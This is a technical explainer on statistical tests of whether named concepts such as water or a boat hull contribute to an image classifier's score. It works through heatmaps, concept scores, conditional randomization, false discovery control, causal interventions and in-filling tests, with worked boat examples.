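# Testing whether an object or other concept contributes to an image classifier's prediction

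## Why testing an object differs from testing pixels

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a number for each class on a fixed list, such as "boat", "horse" or "train". Concept testing checks whether a property of the picture that people can name, such as an object, part, material or texture, contributed to one of those numbers. The literature calls such a property a concept. The methods come partly from explainable AI, which studies why a network produced a given output, and partly from statistics, which has rules for telling an effect from chance.

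*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that pools statistics of small patches over the whole image. Both were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs with labels for twenty classes. They performed similarly on boats, with an average precision of 77.20% for the network and 70.88% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how reliably a score ranks pictures of the class above other pictures. But when the researchers traced the scores back to the pixels, most of the network's score came from the boat, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's score came from the water below it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports the same reliance on water in almost all samples in the dataset. *Towards Explainable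 Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that such a classifier does well on its test set but fails on a boat on a trailer.

The map of important pixels marks only a region in the lower part of the picture. That region contains water, but also a blue-grey colour, a smooth texture and the reflection of a hull, so the map suggests that the water contributed to the prediction but does not establish it.

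### From an image to a score, and back to the pixels

Most classifiers work in two stages. An encoder f turns the image x into an embedding h = f(x), a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that represents the image inside the network. A second function g turns the embedding into the classifier score for one class, ŷ = g(h).

Pixel attribution instead gives every pixel a share of the classifier's score, ŷ. One family of methods takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, ∂ŷ/∂x, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Bach and colleagues used another technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the units of each layer, working from the output back to the pixels. Each layer preserves the total, so the pixel values R in the resulting heatmap add up to the score, ŷ = Σ R.

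Bach and colleagues showed that such heatmaps carry information by replacing image regions with noise. The classifier's score fell faster when they started with the regions the heatmap ranked highest than when they replaced regions in random order. They also compared the average relevance outside the box around the labelled object with the average inside it, to measure how much a classifier relies on context. Both checks concern where the relevant pixels are, which is often not what the user wants to know.

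### What a heatmap leaves open

A single patch of cheek carries evidence of age, sex and skin colour, so if a heatmap highlights a face, any of these could be the reason. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three portraits that a network assigned to the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. The heatmap highlights the eye region in all three. A closer analysis of the network's internal units linked the first prediction to large irises and round eyes, the second to more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows, and the third largely to wrinkles and tear sacs. In another of the paper's examples, the heatmap for a bird, a northern flicker, mainly highlights its eye and red stripe but doesn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered.

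A classifier can use different features from the same part of an image, so an auditor who treats shared location as shared evidence may report a bias that isn't there. *Attention IoU* (2025) examines classifiers for the attributes in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The heatmap for "eyeglasses" overlaps strongly with the heatmap for "male", which could be mistaken for a bias. The paper explains that the classifiers use the area around the eyes for both attributes but rely on different features there.

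Some properties have no location in an image. *Explaining in Style* (2021) names size and colour as attributes that heatmaps cannot explain well. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) found that heatmaps for a network that estimates age from faces were mostly inconclusive, with attention spread over the whole image. Editing the pictures was more informative. Giving a child more hair raised the predicted age considerably, whereas changing skin colour had no consistent effect across the faces.

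Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, set up an experiment in which they knew approximately which concept the network relied on, and found that heatmaps did not convey this to human subjects. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) still observe in *ConEx* that many methods struggle to connect important pixels to meaningful concepts. Another approach is to extract concepts from the trained network, but someone must then look at example patches and decide that a unit stands for, say, "red spot", a step that Achtibat and colleagues, who use this approach, describe as subjective. In concept testing, the user instead names the concept in advance and tests whether it matters.

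### Four ways to measure a concept

A test needs a concept score, a number that measures how strongly the concept is present in each image. Concept scores commonly come from four sources, which differ in the resources they require and the concepts they can describe.

The most direct way to identify the concepts in an image is to ask people. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) consider an auditor who wants to know whether an ambulance classifier relies on the red cross and flashing lights or on the blue sky behind the vehicle. They had crowd workers describe what the important regions showed, then turned the answers into a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept. People understand meaning and notice fine detail, such as an orange stripe or the length of someone's hair, but they have to be paid for every image, and again whenever someone thinks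 of a new concept.

Detectors and segmentation models can locate concepts in an image automatically. A detector draws a box around an object, and a segmentation model marks its exact pixels with a mask. The main advantage is that a later step can erase or repaint the marked region. In 2021 Balayn and colleagues found automatic masks too coarse, because the model they tried returned a whole ambulance as one segment labelled "bus". Tools have improved considerably since then. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every instance. On the most thoroughly checked part of the benchmark, where three people annotated each image and phrase, the model scores 54.1 and humans score 72.8 on a measure that combines recognising whether the object is present with outlining it correctly. Meta has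 since released SAM 3.1, which processes all tracked objects together. Part of the remaining weakness is that phrases can be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues ask whether "mirror" includes the frame, and it is similarly unclear whether "water" includes the wake, the spray and the reflection of the hull. Properties without an outline, such as "old", get no useful mask.

A third option is to define the concept by example. Kim and colleagues collected pictures of the concept (in some experiments only 30, from a search engine), passed them through the network, and found a direction in embedding space that separates them from random pictures. This direction is called a concept activation vector. The method needs no existing labels, so a user can test any concept for which pictures exist. However, the vector also reflects whatever else the examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked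 pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first. Random pictures also yield a vector, but it doesn't represent any concept. Balayn and colleagues say the method usually requires 50 to 150 examples, and each must show the concept cleanly.

Text offers the cheapest route. Vision-language models such as CLIP contain one encoder for images and one for text, and their training brings the embeddings of a picture and a matching caption close together. If the classifier works on such an embedding, the phrase "water" gives a concept vector c, and the concept score is the projection

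z = c·h,

that is, the sum of the products of matching entries in c and h. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, use this score, which with suitable scaling lies between −1 and 1. A new concept costs one pass through the text encoder and no annotated images.

A concept's score may respond to things that usually appear with the concept. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared images of one class that show a certain part with images of the same class that do not. For birds, the average CLIP scores were 15.58 with the part visible and 15.61 without it, but 12.73 for a different class that lacks the part. Across three datasets, the same-class group without the concept scored higher in 40 to 50% of comparisons. If the "water" score likewise rises because a picture shows a boat, it will be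 associated with the "boat" score even in a classifier that ignores water.

### Chance, error and correlated concepts

Suppose 500 photographs each have a boat score and a water score, and the two scores rise together. The association could be a coincidence in these 500 photographs. A statistical test starts with a null hypothesis, here that water makes no difference to the boat score, and a test statistic, a number that should be large if the null hypothesis is false. The correlation between the two scores could be the test statistic here. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a threshold, usually 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

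A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, such as reporting that water is important when the classifier never used it. A valid test with threshold 0.05 makes this error at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the concept has a 95% chance of being important, though it is often misread that way. The opposite error is missing a concept that matters, and a test that rarely does so has high power.

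Testing many concepts multiplies the opportunities for error. With 20 irrelevant concepts and a threshold of 0.05, one false finding is to be expected on average. The false discovery rate addresses the list as a whole. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, define it as the expected value of

(number of false findings) / (number of findings),

with the ratio set to zero when there are no findings. Holding it at 10% means that, over many repetitions, at most a tenth of the reported concepts are false on average. A single list can do much worse, particularly when the tests are correlated. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, explain why this matters with an oncologist who receives a treatment recommendation and a list of the genes behind it. False entries could make the doctor distrust a sound model, or trust one for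 using cancer genes that it in fact ignored.

Such guarantees are still unusual. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which deals with networks that read DNA, observes that most concept methods rank and visualise without reporting statistical confidence, and it places Kim and colleagues in that group. This is slightly unfair, because they do run a significance test. But the test checks whether a result holds when they retrain the concept vector against new random pictures, so it offers no guarantee about the population of images. Teneggi and Sulam do control the error, for a small set of concepts chosen beforehand.

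Besides chance, a test must account for concepts that occur together. Photographs with water tend to have a horizon and a wide sky. If a classifier relied on the horizon alone, its boat score would still correlate with water, and more photographs would only make the correlation more certain. Testing for conditional independence addresses this problem. Two quantities A and B are conditionally independent given C if B carries no further information about A once C is known, or P(A | B, C) = P(A | C). Teneggi and Sulam give the example of a "dog" score that depends on "stick" when stick is the only concept considered, but might not after accounting for "tail" and "paws".

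Ignoring C can also hide a real dependence. Candès and colleagues describe two independent fair coins and an outcome that equals 1 when exactly one coin shows heads and 0 otherwise. The two coins together determine the outcome, but neither alone gives any information about it. Each coin therefore has zero correlation with the outcome, but a test that conditions on the other coin can detect the dependence.

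### The conditional randomization test

Candès and colleagues proposed a general way to test conditional independence. Let A be the boat score, B the water score, and C the scores for the other concepts, say sky, horizon and hull. The test runs as follows:

1. Compute a statistic T from the real values of A, B and C over all images.
2. For each image, discard the water score and draw a new one from the distribution of B given that image's C. Leave A and C as they are.
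3. Compute the statistic again, and repeat the draw K times to obtain T₁, …, T_K.
4. Report p = (1 + number of draws with T_k ≥ T) / (K + 1).

If 2 of 99 draws reach the real value, for instance, p = 3/100 = 0.03.

The joint distribution of A, B and C factors as P(A, B, C) = P(C) · P(A | C) · P(B | A, C). Under the null hypothesis, B gives no information about A once C is known, so the last factor is just P(B | C). The replacement B̃ is drawn from P(B | C) without using A, so P(A, B̃, C) is the same product, and replacing B leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The real statistic then comes from the same distribution as the K artificial ones and is no more likely than any of them to be among the largest. If it is among the largest, that counts as evidence against the null hypothesis.

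The argument holds for any classifier and any test statistic. A poorly chosen statistic reduces the test's power but doesn't affect its Type I error. The argument does require knowing the distribution of B given C. Candès and colleagues acknowledge that their approach still requires prior knowledge, but of a different kind. They model the variables, whereas the classical approach models how the outcome depends on them. Their approach makes sense when unlabelled data are plentiful, as they often are with photographs. If the sampler, the procedure that supplies the draws, is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

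The number of tests also affects how much computation is needed. The smallest possible p-value from K draws is 1/(K + 1). In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control the false discovery rate, the cutoff for m tests, a target rate q and R findings is qR/m. For a single finding among 20 concepts at a 10% rate, the cutoff is 0.005, which requires at least 199 draws. That is manageable for 20 concepts. Teneggi and Sulam contrast this with images of more than 100,000 pixels, where even learning the conditional distribution may take a lot of computation.

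### What takes the concept's place

Replacing pixels is a well-defined operation because pixels are coordinates of the input, so one can list the coordinates to replace and leave the others unchanged. Burns and colleagues regard a feature as important if replacing it with an uninformative draw produces a surprising change in the output. In a picture of two impalas, they replaced each animal in turn with plausible content from a generative model (in-filling) and ran the classifier again. Replacing the animal on the right sharply lowered the probability of "impala", while replacing the one on the left hardly changed it, although LIME, a popular explanation method, had selected only the left one. The tester still has to choose the new content, and Burns and colleagues want it to resemble real images because networks can behave strangely on anything else.

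A concept is a function of many pixels. The water score z = c·h depends on the whole embedding h, which depends on the whole image. Many embeddings have the same score, so lowering z does not determine a new embedding, let alone a new image. Whoever designs the test must therefore decide what replaces the concept and what stays fixed. Teneggi and Sulam note that earlier tests treated input coordinates as the features, and that it was unclear how to extend those tests to concepts.

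In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) find the patches that match a phrase, hide them, and measure how far the classifier's score falls. They have seven ways to hide a patch, including blurring it, shifting its hue, and filling it with black, white or the mean colour. For each image, they use the one that moves the embedding most nearly along the concept's vector. This rule makes the choice of replacement explicit, but it does not keep everything else fixed. For example, hiding a mouth to remove a smile also removes any lipstick. Editing the image can also change more than the intended concept, and *Explainability Requires Interactivity* reports that its edits to skin colour slightly altered facial features.

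When B is a concept score, the conditional randomization test replaces entries in a table of scores, without editing any images or rerunning the classifier. It checks whether the recorded boat scores fit the real entries better than the substitutes, so its result is about a population of images.

What replaces a removed object can change the test result. Suppose a classifier's boat score depends only on blue in the lower half of the picture. Painting the water grey would make the score drop sharply, but replacing the water with a blue tarpaulin would leave the score unchanged, even though both edits remove the water and keep the same boat.

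## Stating the hypothesis

Whether a concept matters to a classifier can mean several things, and the answer can depend on which is meant. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish these meanings by what would make a feature irrelevant. The feature might be unrelated to the outcome, add nothing to the other features, never enter the prediction formula, bring no gain in accuracy, or have no causal effect. Each of these is a separate null hypothesis. Raskutti et al. warn against swapping one method for another, or benchmarking the two against each other, unless both target the same null hypothesis.

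The answers can differ widely, as this example shows. Half of 1,000 photographs contain water. A hull appears in 80% of the photographs with water and in 20% of those without, where the boat might be on a trailer or in a shed. The classifier's boat score is 0.9 for every photograph with water and 0.1 for every other photograph, so hulls have no effect on the score.

| | Hull | No hull |
|---|---|---|
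| Water | 400 photographs, score 0.9 | 100 photographs, score 0.9 |
| No water | 100 photographs, score 0.1 | 400 photographs, score 0.1 |

The mean score is (400 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.74 for photographs with a hull and 0.26 for those without. But within each row of the table, the score is the same with or without a hull.

### Independence over a population

Let Ŷ be the classifier score and Z_j the score of concept j, both in capitals because they vary from image to image. The first null hypothesis of Teneggi and Sulam is

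Ŷ ⫫ Z_j,

where ⫫ means "is independent of". In words, knowing how strongly the concept is present gives no information about the classifier score. In the example this is false for water and also for the hull. Rejecting it for the hull is not a Type I error, because hulls do predict the score. The mistake would be to conclude that the classifier looks at hulls.

Sometimes this is the hypothesis an auditor needs to test. Raskutti and colleagues point out that demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires a prediction to be independent of a protected attribute such as sex. An auditor checking whether a classifier gives men higher scores than women may care about the difference regardless of which features produce it.

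Considering one concept at a time can mislead badly about what a classifier relies on. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on images that never showed the rim of a microscope lens, so it could not have learned to rely on the rim. They then audited it on images to which they had added the rim, mostly in cases of melanoma. They measured the rim's importance with a linear probe, a simple model fitted to predict the concept from the network's internal representation. The importance rose as the correlation between rim and melanoma in the audit images rose from 0.30 to 0.94, reaching up to 12% of the total for all the concepts and classes considered. A test of Ŷ ⫫ Z_j would have the same problem, because any competent classifier gives melanomas a higher melanoma score and the rim appears mostly in images of melanoma.

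### Orthogonal does not mean independent

If the classifier is linear, its score is ŷ = w·h, where w is a list of weights and h the embedding. It is tempting to skip the data and compare w with the concept vector c. If w·c = 0, the two vectors are orthogonal, and moving the embedding along c leaves the score unchanged:

w·(h + tc) = w·h + t(w·c) = w·h.

This depends only on the classifier, whereas independence also depends on which embeddings occur in the population. For example, suppose an embedding has two coordinates, H₁ and H₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. If w = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1), the vectors are orthogonal, but the classifier score is H₁ and the concept score is H₂, so their correlation is 0.8.

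The scores can also be independent when the vectors are not orthogonal. With c = (−0.8, 1), the product w·c is −0.8. The concept score is now H₂ − 0.8H₁, and its covariance with the classifier score is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. If the coordinates are jointly normal, zero covariance means that the scores are independent.

*Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, the published version of Teneggi and Sulam's paper, proves that neither property implies the other for vectors of length 1 in three or more dimensions. One half of the proof uses embeddings spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. Any two coordinates are then uncorrelated but dependent, because the squares of the coordinates must add up to 1. If one coordinate is 0.9, no other can exceed about 0.44 in absolute value. A test for correlation alone would miss this dependence.

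### Independence given the other concepts

The second null hypothesis takes the other concepts into account:

Ŷ ⫫ Z_j | Z_−j,

where Z_−j stands for the scores of all the concepts on the list except j. Rejecting it means that concept j carries information about the classifier score that the rest of the list lacks. In the example the null hypothesis is true for the hull, since the score is 0.9 for every photograph with water and 0.1 for every other. It is false for water, because among photographs with a hull the score is still 0.9 with water and 0.1 without.

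The answer depends on which concepts are on the list. If nobody thought to include water, and the list contains only "hull" and concepts unrelated to hulls or water, the hull appears to matter again.

The answer also depends on whether the outcome is the classifier's prediction or the true label. If the correct label is "boat" whenever there is a hull, then even after accounting for water, the hull carries information about the label but not about this classifier's score. Teneggi and Sulam test the prediction. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* instead tests whether groups of units inside a network are related to the measured outcome, given the other units in the same layer. When the test uses the units' activations, a positive result shows that they encode something useful for predicting the outcome, but not that the network's output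 relies on them. For that claim, the paper uses relevance scores traced back from the output.

Rane and colleagues applied a conditional test to a network that estimates age from brain scans. For each of eight concepts, they tested whether the prediction depended on it given the person's true age and the other seven concepts. A linear probe had ranked employment status first, but the conditional test found no significant dependence on it. It did detect dependence on the scan date, a reaction time and the frequency of drinking. By the researchers' measure, the scan date explained only 0.4% of the variation in the predictions and the other two about 0.1% each, compared with 77% for age. With 3,738 participants, a test can detect a dependence that hardly affects the predictions.

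No test of this hypothesis works without assumptions. *Localizing predictive concepts* cites a theorem by the statisticians Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters, which applies to continuous data. If a test keeps its Type I error below a threshold for every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, its power cannot exceed that threshold against any alternative, so it does no better than rejecting at random. The conditional randomization test avoids this limit by assuming that the distribution of the concept given the other concepts is known.

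### The problem with holding everything else fixed

Conditioning on more of the image might seem safer. The extreme case is to condition on the entire input apart from the feature of interest:

Ŷ ⫫ X_j | X_−j,

where X_j is one pixel, say, and X_−j is the rest of the image. Burns and colleagues argue that for an ordinary neural network this null hypothesis is always false, so testing it is pointless.

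The network is deterministic, so the full input fixes the score at f(x_j, x_−j). Once X_−j is known, X_j carries no further information about the score only if the score is the same for every value of x_j that can occur with that x_−j. In a dense network, nearly every input has some path to the output, so changing one pixel will usually alter the score, if only in the sixth decimal place. There are exceptions, such as a pixel whose value follows exactly from the rest of the image, but they are of little practical use. With enough precision, a test would report nearly every pixel as important.

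The null hypothesis can also be false for a concept when the scores differ only slightly. Suppose a more realistic boat classifier gives 0.9003 to photographs with water and a hull, and 0.9000 to those with water alone. The null hypothesis is false because the hull provides information about the score even when water is known, although the difference is only 0.0003.

Teneggi and Sulam avoid the extreme case because they condition on about 20 concept scores, while a CLIP embedding may have 768 entries. Many embeddings share the same 20 scores, so the classifier score can still vary when those are fixed, and the null hypothesis can be true even if the classifier is not flat in any direction. The null hypothesis may still rarely hold exactly. On a dataset of animal photographs, Teneggi and Sulam tested 20 concepts per class, including ten that were absent from the class. For most concepts, the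 tests rejected the null hypothesis more often than the 5% expected if it were true. They therefore counted only the ten highest-ranked concepts as important. The other rejections are not necessarily errors, since the absence of a concept such as stripes can also affect a score.

### Is the score surprisingly high?

Burns and colleagues replace conditional independence with a comparison. Choose a set S of input features, such as the pixels of one object, and a distribution Q that supplies new content for them given the rest of the image. Let x̃ be the image after replacement, and let T be a statistic of the classifier's output, for example the score itself. The null hypothesis is that the observed statistic tends to be no higher than the statistic after replacement. Formally, for every threshold u,

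P(T(f(x)) > u) ≤ P(T(f(x̃)) > u).

To test the hypothesis, one replaces the features K times and computes the p-value from the observed and new scores, as in the conditional randomization test.

Say a photograph containing both water and a hull has a score of 0.9. If 99 replacements turn the water into concrete, every new score is 0.1 and p = 1/100 = 0.01. If the replacements instead remove the hull and keep the water, every new score is 0.9 and p = 1. The test correctly shows that the water matters and the hull does not.

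The result depends heavily on Q. If Q fills the erased region with whatever usually surrounds a hull, about 79 of the 99 replacements will contain water again, and p will be about 0.80. Water still determines the score, but a high score is unsurprising for a photograph with a hull. The replacement therefore has to be uninformative as well as realistic. Concrete meets both requirements here, because a fifth of the photographs with a hull have no water.

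The comparison also only partly solves the problem of trivial effects. If replacing a corner pixel moves the score slightly up or down, the observed score will lie somewhere in the middle and the test will usually not reject. But in the classifier that gives 0.9003 with a hull and 0.9000 without, every replacement of the hull lowers the score, so p is again 0.01. The p-value reflects the rank of the observed score and does not measure the size of the drop. A tester who wants to ignore such small differences can define T to do so, for instance by rounding the score to two decimals, but should report the drop either way.

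### One image, with some concepts known

Burns and colleagues hold everything outside S fixed. In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) let the tester fix only some of the other features. In their example, a clinician wants to know whether a model's prediction for one patient depends on age when blood pressure and weight are known. The test compares two distributions of the model's output. In the first, age, blood pressure and weight keep the patient's values and the remaining features are drawn at random. In the second, age is drawn at random as well. If all the other features are fixed, the first distribution shrinks to the single number f(x), and the test becomes the one Burns and colleagues use. If fewer are fixed, both outputs are random.

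The third null hypothesis of Teneggi and Sulam carries this over to concepts. For an image with concept scores z, choose a set S of concepts to hold fixed. Draw a random embedding from those that have the image's scores for the concepts in S, pass it to the classifier, and call the resulting score Ŷ(S). The null hypothesis for a concept j outside S is

Ŷ(S ∪ {j}) =ᵈ Ŷ(S),

where =ᵈ means "has the same distribution as". Adding the observed value of concept j then makes no difference to the range of likely scores.

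For the photograph with water and a hull, the distributions are as follows.

| Concept tested | Concepts held fixed (S) | Chance of a 0.9 score with the concept added | Chance without it | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | none | 80% | 50% | false |
| Hull | water | 100% | 100% | true |
| Water | none | 100% | 50% | false |
| Water | hull | 100% | 80% | false |

Saying that the hull mattered for this photograph is incomplete without specifying which other concepts are in S. With 20 concepts, each has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible sets, far too many to test, so Teneggi and Sulam averaged over 100 random sets of a fixed size in their experiments. When the set is small, a concept can get credit for the effects of concepts that tend to appear with it. Larger sets reduce that risk but make real effects harder to detect, because each additional concept shifts the distribution less.

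A local result can differ from the global one. Teneggi and Sulam give the example of "fishing", which may be unimportant for the class "English springer", a breed of dog, but matters for a picture of one in water. Even the local test takes its comparison embeddings from other images that resemble the picture in the chosen concepts, rather than changing the picture itself.

### Changing the concept

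All three of Teneggi and Sulam's hypotheses concern association. Testing how the prediction would change if the hull were removed requires a hypothesis about an intervention. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of images in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, and a bicycle classifier that ignores cars. Bicycle scores will be higher in images with cars, but editing the cars out will hardly change them.

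The usual notation for an intervention is do(Z_j = a), meaning that someone sets the concept to a. The null hypothesis is that the distribution

P(Ŷ | do(Z_j = a))

is the same for every value of a. In the boat example, adding a hull to every photograph leaves the water where it was, so the mean score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Removing every hull also gives 0.5. The hull has no effect, even though the observed means are 0.74 and 0.26. Setting water gives 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 0.8, which is what Goyal and colleagues call the causal concept effect.

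A concept can be correlated with a class without affecting a classifier's predictions. In one experiment, a network learned to tell horizontal from vertical bars in a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Recolouring the bars did not change its predictions, so it had learned to ignore colour. The concept-vector method of Kim and colleagues nevertheless gave colour an importance of 1.0, the highest possible score.

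In the boat example, conditioning on water and intervening on the hull lead to the same conclusion, but the two methods can disagree. If water and hulls always appeared together, neither would add information about the prediction once the other was known, so the conditional null hypothesis would be true for both. An intervention could still show that only water matters, provided someone could produce a convincing picture of one without the other. The methods can also disagree when a classifier responds to a consequence of the concept being tested. If a classifier responds to the wake behind a moving boat, the boat's motion adds no information once the wake is known, yet stopping the boat would remove the wake and lower the score.

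Goyal and colleagues assume that an intervention can change one concept without changing any others. This assumption fails if, for example, two concepts are mutually exclusive.

A similar dispute concerns SHAP, a popular software package that divides a prediction among the input features. The hull's credit depends on the average score when the hull is known and water is not. This average is 0.74 if water is drawn from its distribution given a hull, and 0.5 if water is drawn without regard to the hull. Since the overall mean is 0.5, the hull gets a credit of 0.24 in the first case and none in the second. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the second, unconditional approach and attribute the confusion to mixing up observation and intervention. Teneggi and colleagues use the first, conditional approach because the model learned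 from realistic combinations of features. In this example, the unconditional approach gives the right answer about whether the classifier uses hulls. With real photographs, it may produce combinations the network has never seen, such as a ship's hull in a living room, and the network's scores for those may mean little.

### Choosing a hypothesis

The choice of hypothesis depends on how the user will use the result. Someone auditing a model may want to know whether scores differ between groups of images, or whether a concept contributes anything beyond the other concepts. Explaining one decision requires a local hypothesis and a statement of what stays fixed. A suspected shortcut calls for an intervention, although a conditional test can narrow down the candidates first. Rane and colleagues recommend following up observational findings with an intervention. They did this for a network that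 seemed to detect binge drinking from brain scans, after their analysis suggested that it mostly recognised sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, where chance would give 50%.

The last two columns show whether each null hypothesis is true in the boat example. For the two local hypotheses, the image is the photograph with water and a hull.

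| Practical question | Null hypothesis | Hull | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model: do scores differ with the concept? | Ŷ ⫫ Z_j | false | false |
| Auditing a model: does the concept add to the others on the list? | Ŷ ⫫ Z_j given Z_−j | true | false |
| Explaining one decision: does the concept's value shift the likely score, given the concepts in S? | Ŷ(S ∪ {j}) =ᵈ Ŷ(S) | false if S is empty, true if S contains water | false |
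| Explaining one decision: is the score surprisingly high compared with scores after replacement? | T(f(x)) tends to be no higher than T(f(x̃)) | true | false if the replacements contain no water |
| Finding a shortcut: would the score change if only this concept changed? | Ŷ has the same distribution under do(Z_j = a) for every a | true | false |

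## Replacing the object's region of the image

One way to find out whether a boat classifier uses the hull is to remove the hull from a photograph and run the classifier again. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the object. A person can draw a box around it, or a detector or segmentation model can locate it.
2. Mark its pixels with a mask, and widen the mask slightly so that no edge of the object remains.
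3. Erase the marked pixels and use an in-filling model to generate plausible content from the rest of the image.
4. Run the classifier on the new image.
5. Compare the new score with the original one.

A drop in the score after an object is replaced suggests that the object matters, but the drop may also depend on the fill. Suppose the boat score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when open water replaces the hull. A different fill might have given a score of 0.8, or the fill might have left a blurred patch that lowers the score whatever was there before. Burns and colleagues proposed two tests that deal with chance variation in the scores, but neither protects against bad fills.

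### Many fills per region

The Interpretability Randomization Test checks whether the original score is unusually high compared with the scores after replacement. For each region, the tester generates K fills and runs the classifier on each filled image. As in the conditional randomization test, p = (1 + number of fills scoring at least as high as the original) / (K + 1), so 2 such fills out of 99 give p = 0.03. This version only finds objects that raise the score. To find objects that lower it, such as a trailer under a boat, the tester also has to check whether the original score is unusually low.

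Testing several regions requires a correction for multiple testing. With five regions and a target false discovery rate of 0.2, the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff for a single finding is 0.2/5 = 0.04, and reaching it takes at least 24 fills per region. This procedure is valid if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, but tests on regions of one photograph may meet neither condition. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure allows any dependence but divides the cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.28, which raises the minimum to 57 fills per region.

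Burns and colleagues tried the test on artificial data with known important features, again with a target rate of 0.2. For a neural network with independent features, the test found 98% of the important ones, and 14% of its findings were false. With correlated features, it found 72% of the important ones. For a model with sharp thresholds and correlated features, it found none, so a failure to find important features does not show that there are none.

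The fills also have to differ from each other, and some in-filling models always return the same content for the same gap. If 99 identical fills all scored below the original, the test would give p = 0.01 on the basis of a single comparison.

In 2020, Burns and colleagues considered it impractical to run a large generative model thousands of times per region. Generating fills is still slow. The method in *DORS* (Tang, Liu and Wang, 2026) for removing objects from crowded scenes takes 4.85 seconds per image, so 99 fills for each of five objects would take about 40 minutes per photograph. In *OSOR*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) generate the fill in one step instead of the usual tens of steps, and report speeds 4 to 30 times those of earlier methods. A tenfold speedup would cut the 40 minutes to four, provided the faster model still produces varied fills.

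### One fill per region

The One-Shot Feature Test needs only one fill per region. For each region i, the tester computes the difference

z_i = original score − score after replacement.

If a region does not matter, both scores come from the same distribution, and the difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The test looks for the smallest threshold z* that satisfies

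(1 + number of regions with z_i ≤ −z*) / (number of regions with z_i ≥ z*) ≤ α,

where α is the target false discovery rate, and selects every region with a difference of at least z*.

This is the rule in the paper's Theorem 1. The printed algorithm instead counts the regions with z_i ≥ −z* in the numerator, which is a sign error. For a positive threshold, that count includes every region counted in the denominator, so the ratio would always exceed 1 and the test would never select anything.

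For example, suppose that six of twelve regions have a difference of 0.4, three have 0.05 and three have −0.05. At a threshold of 0.4 the ratio is 1/6 ≈ 0.17, which is below 0.2, so the test selects those six regions. If one of the negative differences were −0.5 instead of −0.05, the ratio would be 2/6 ≈ 0.33. No other threshold would give a lower ratio, so the test would select nothing.

Because the numerator is at least 1, a false discovery rate of 0.2 requires at least five selections (1/5 = 0.20, whereas 1/4 = 0.25). A photograph with only four regions therefore cannot yield a finding on its own, even if removing the boat reduces the score to zero.

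One solution is to pool regions from many photographs, but this weakens the guarantee because the theorem assumes that the differences are independent, and regions of the same image share their surroundings. For independent images with at most N regions each, Burns and colleagues prove only that the false discovery rate is at most N × α. With five regions per image and α = 0.2, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 1. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.2, the tester would have to set α = 0.04, and the test would then need at least 25 selections. In the simulations, the false discovery rate was much lower than the bound, reaching at most 0.212 for a target of 0.2.

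### The 2020 experiment on photographs

Burns and colleagues applied the one-shot test to Inception v3, then a widely used classifier, on 50 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. In one run, they drew boxes by hand around objects, parts of objects and pieces of background. In a second run, they used boxes from an object detector plus random ones. With α = 0.2, the test selected 72 of the 222 hand-drawn boxes and 50 of the 169 automatic ones, and the selected boxes often contained the object that gave the image its label. The hand-drawn boxes averaged 4.4 per image, so at least one image had five or more. Because of this, the bound for pooled images gave no guarantee for the hand-drawn run.

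The selections were only moderately stable. When the researchers shifted the automatic boxes diagonally by one pixel and repeated the test, the average overlap between two lists of selected boxes was 0.749 (the number of boxes on both lists divided by the number on at least one). Two lists of 50 boxes with that overlap would share about 43. A one-pixel shift hardly changes what a box contains, but it produces a new fill.

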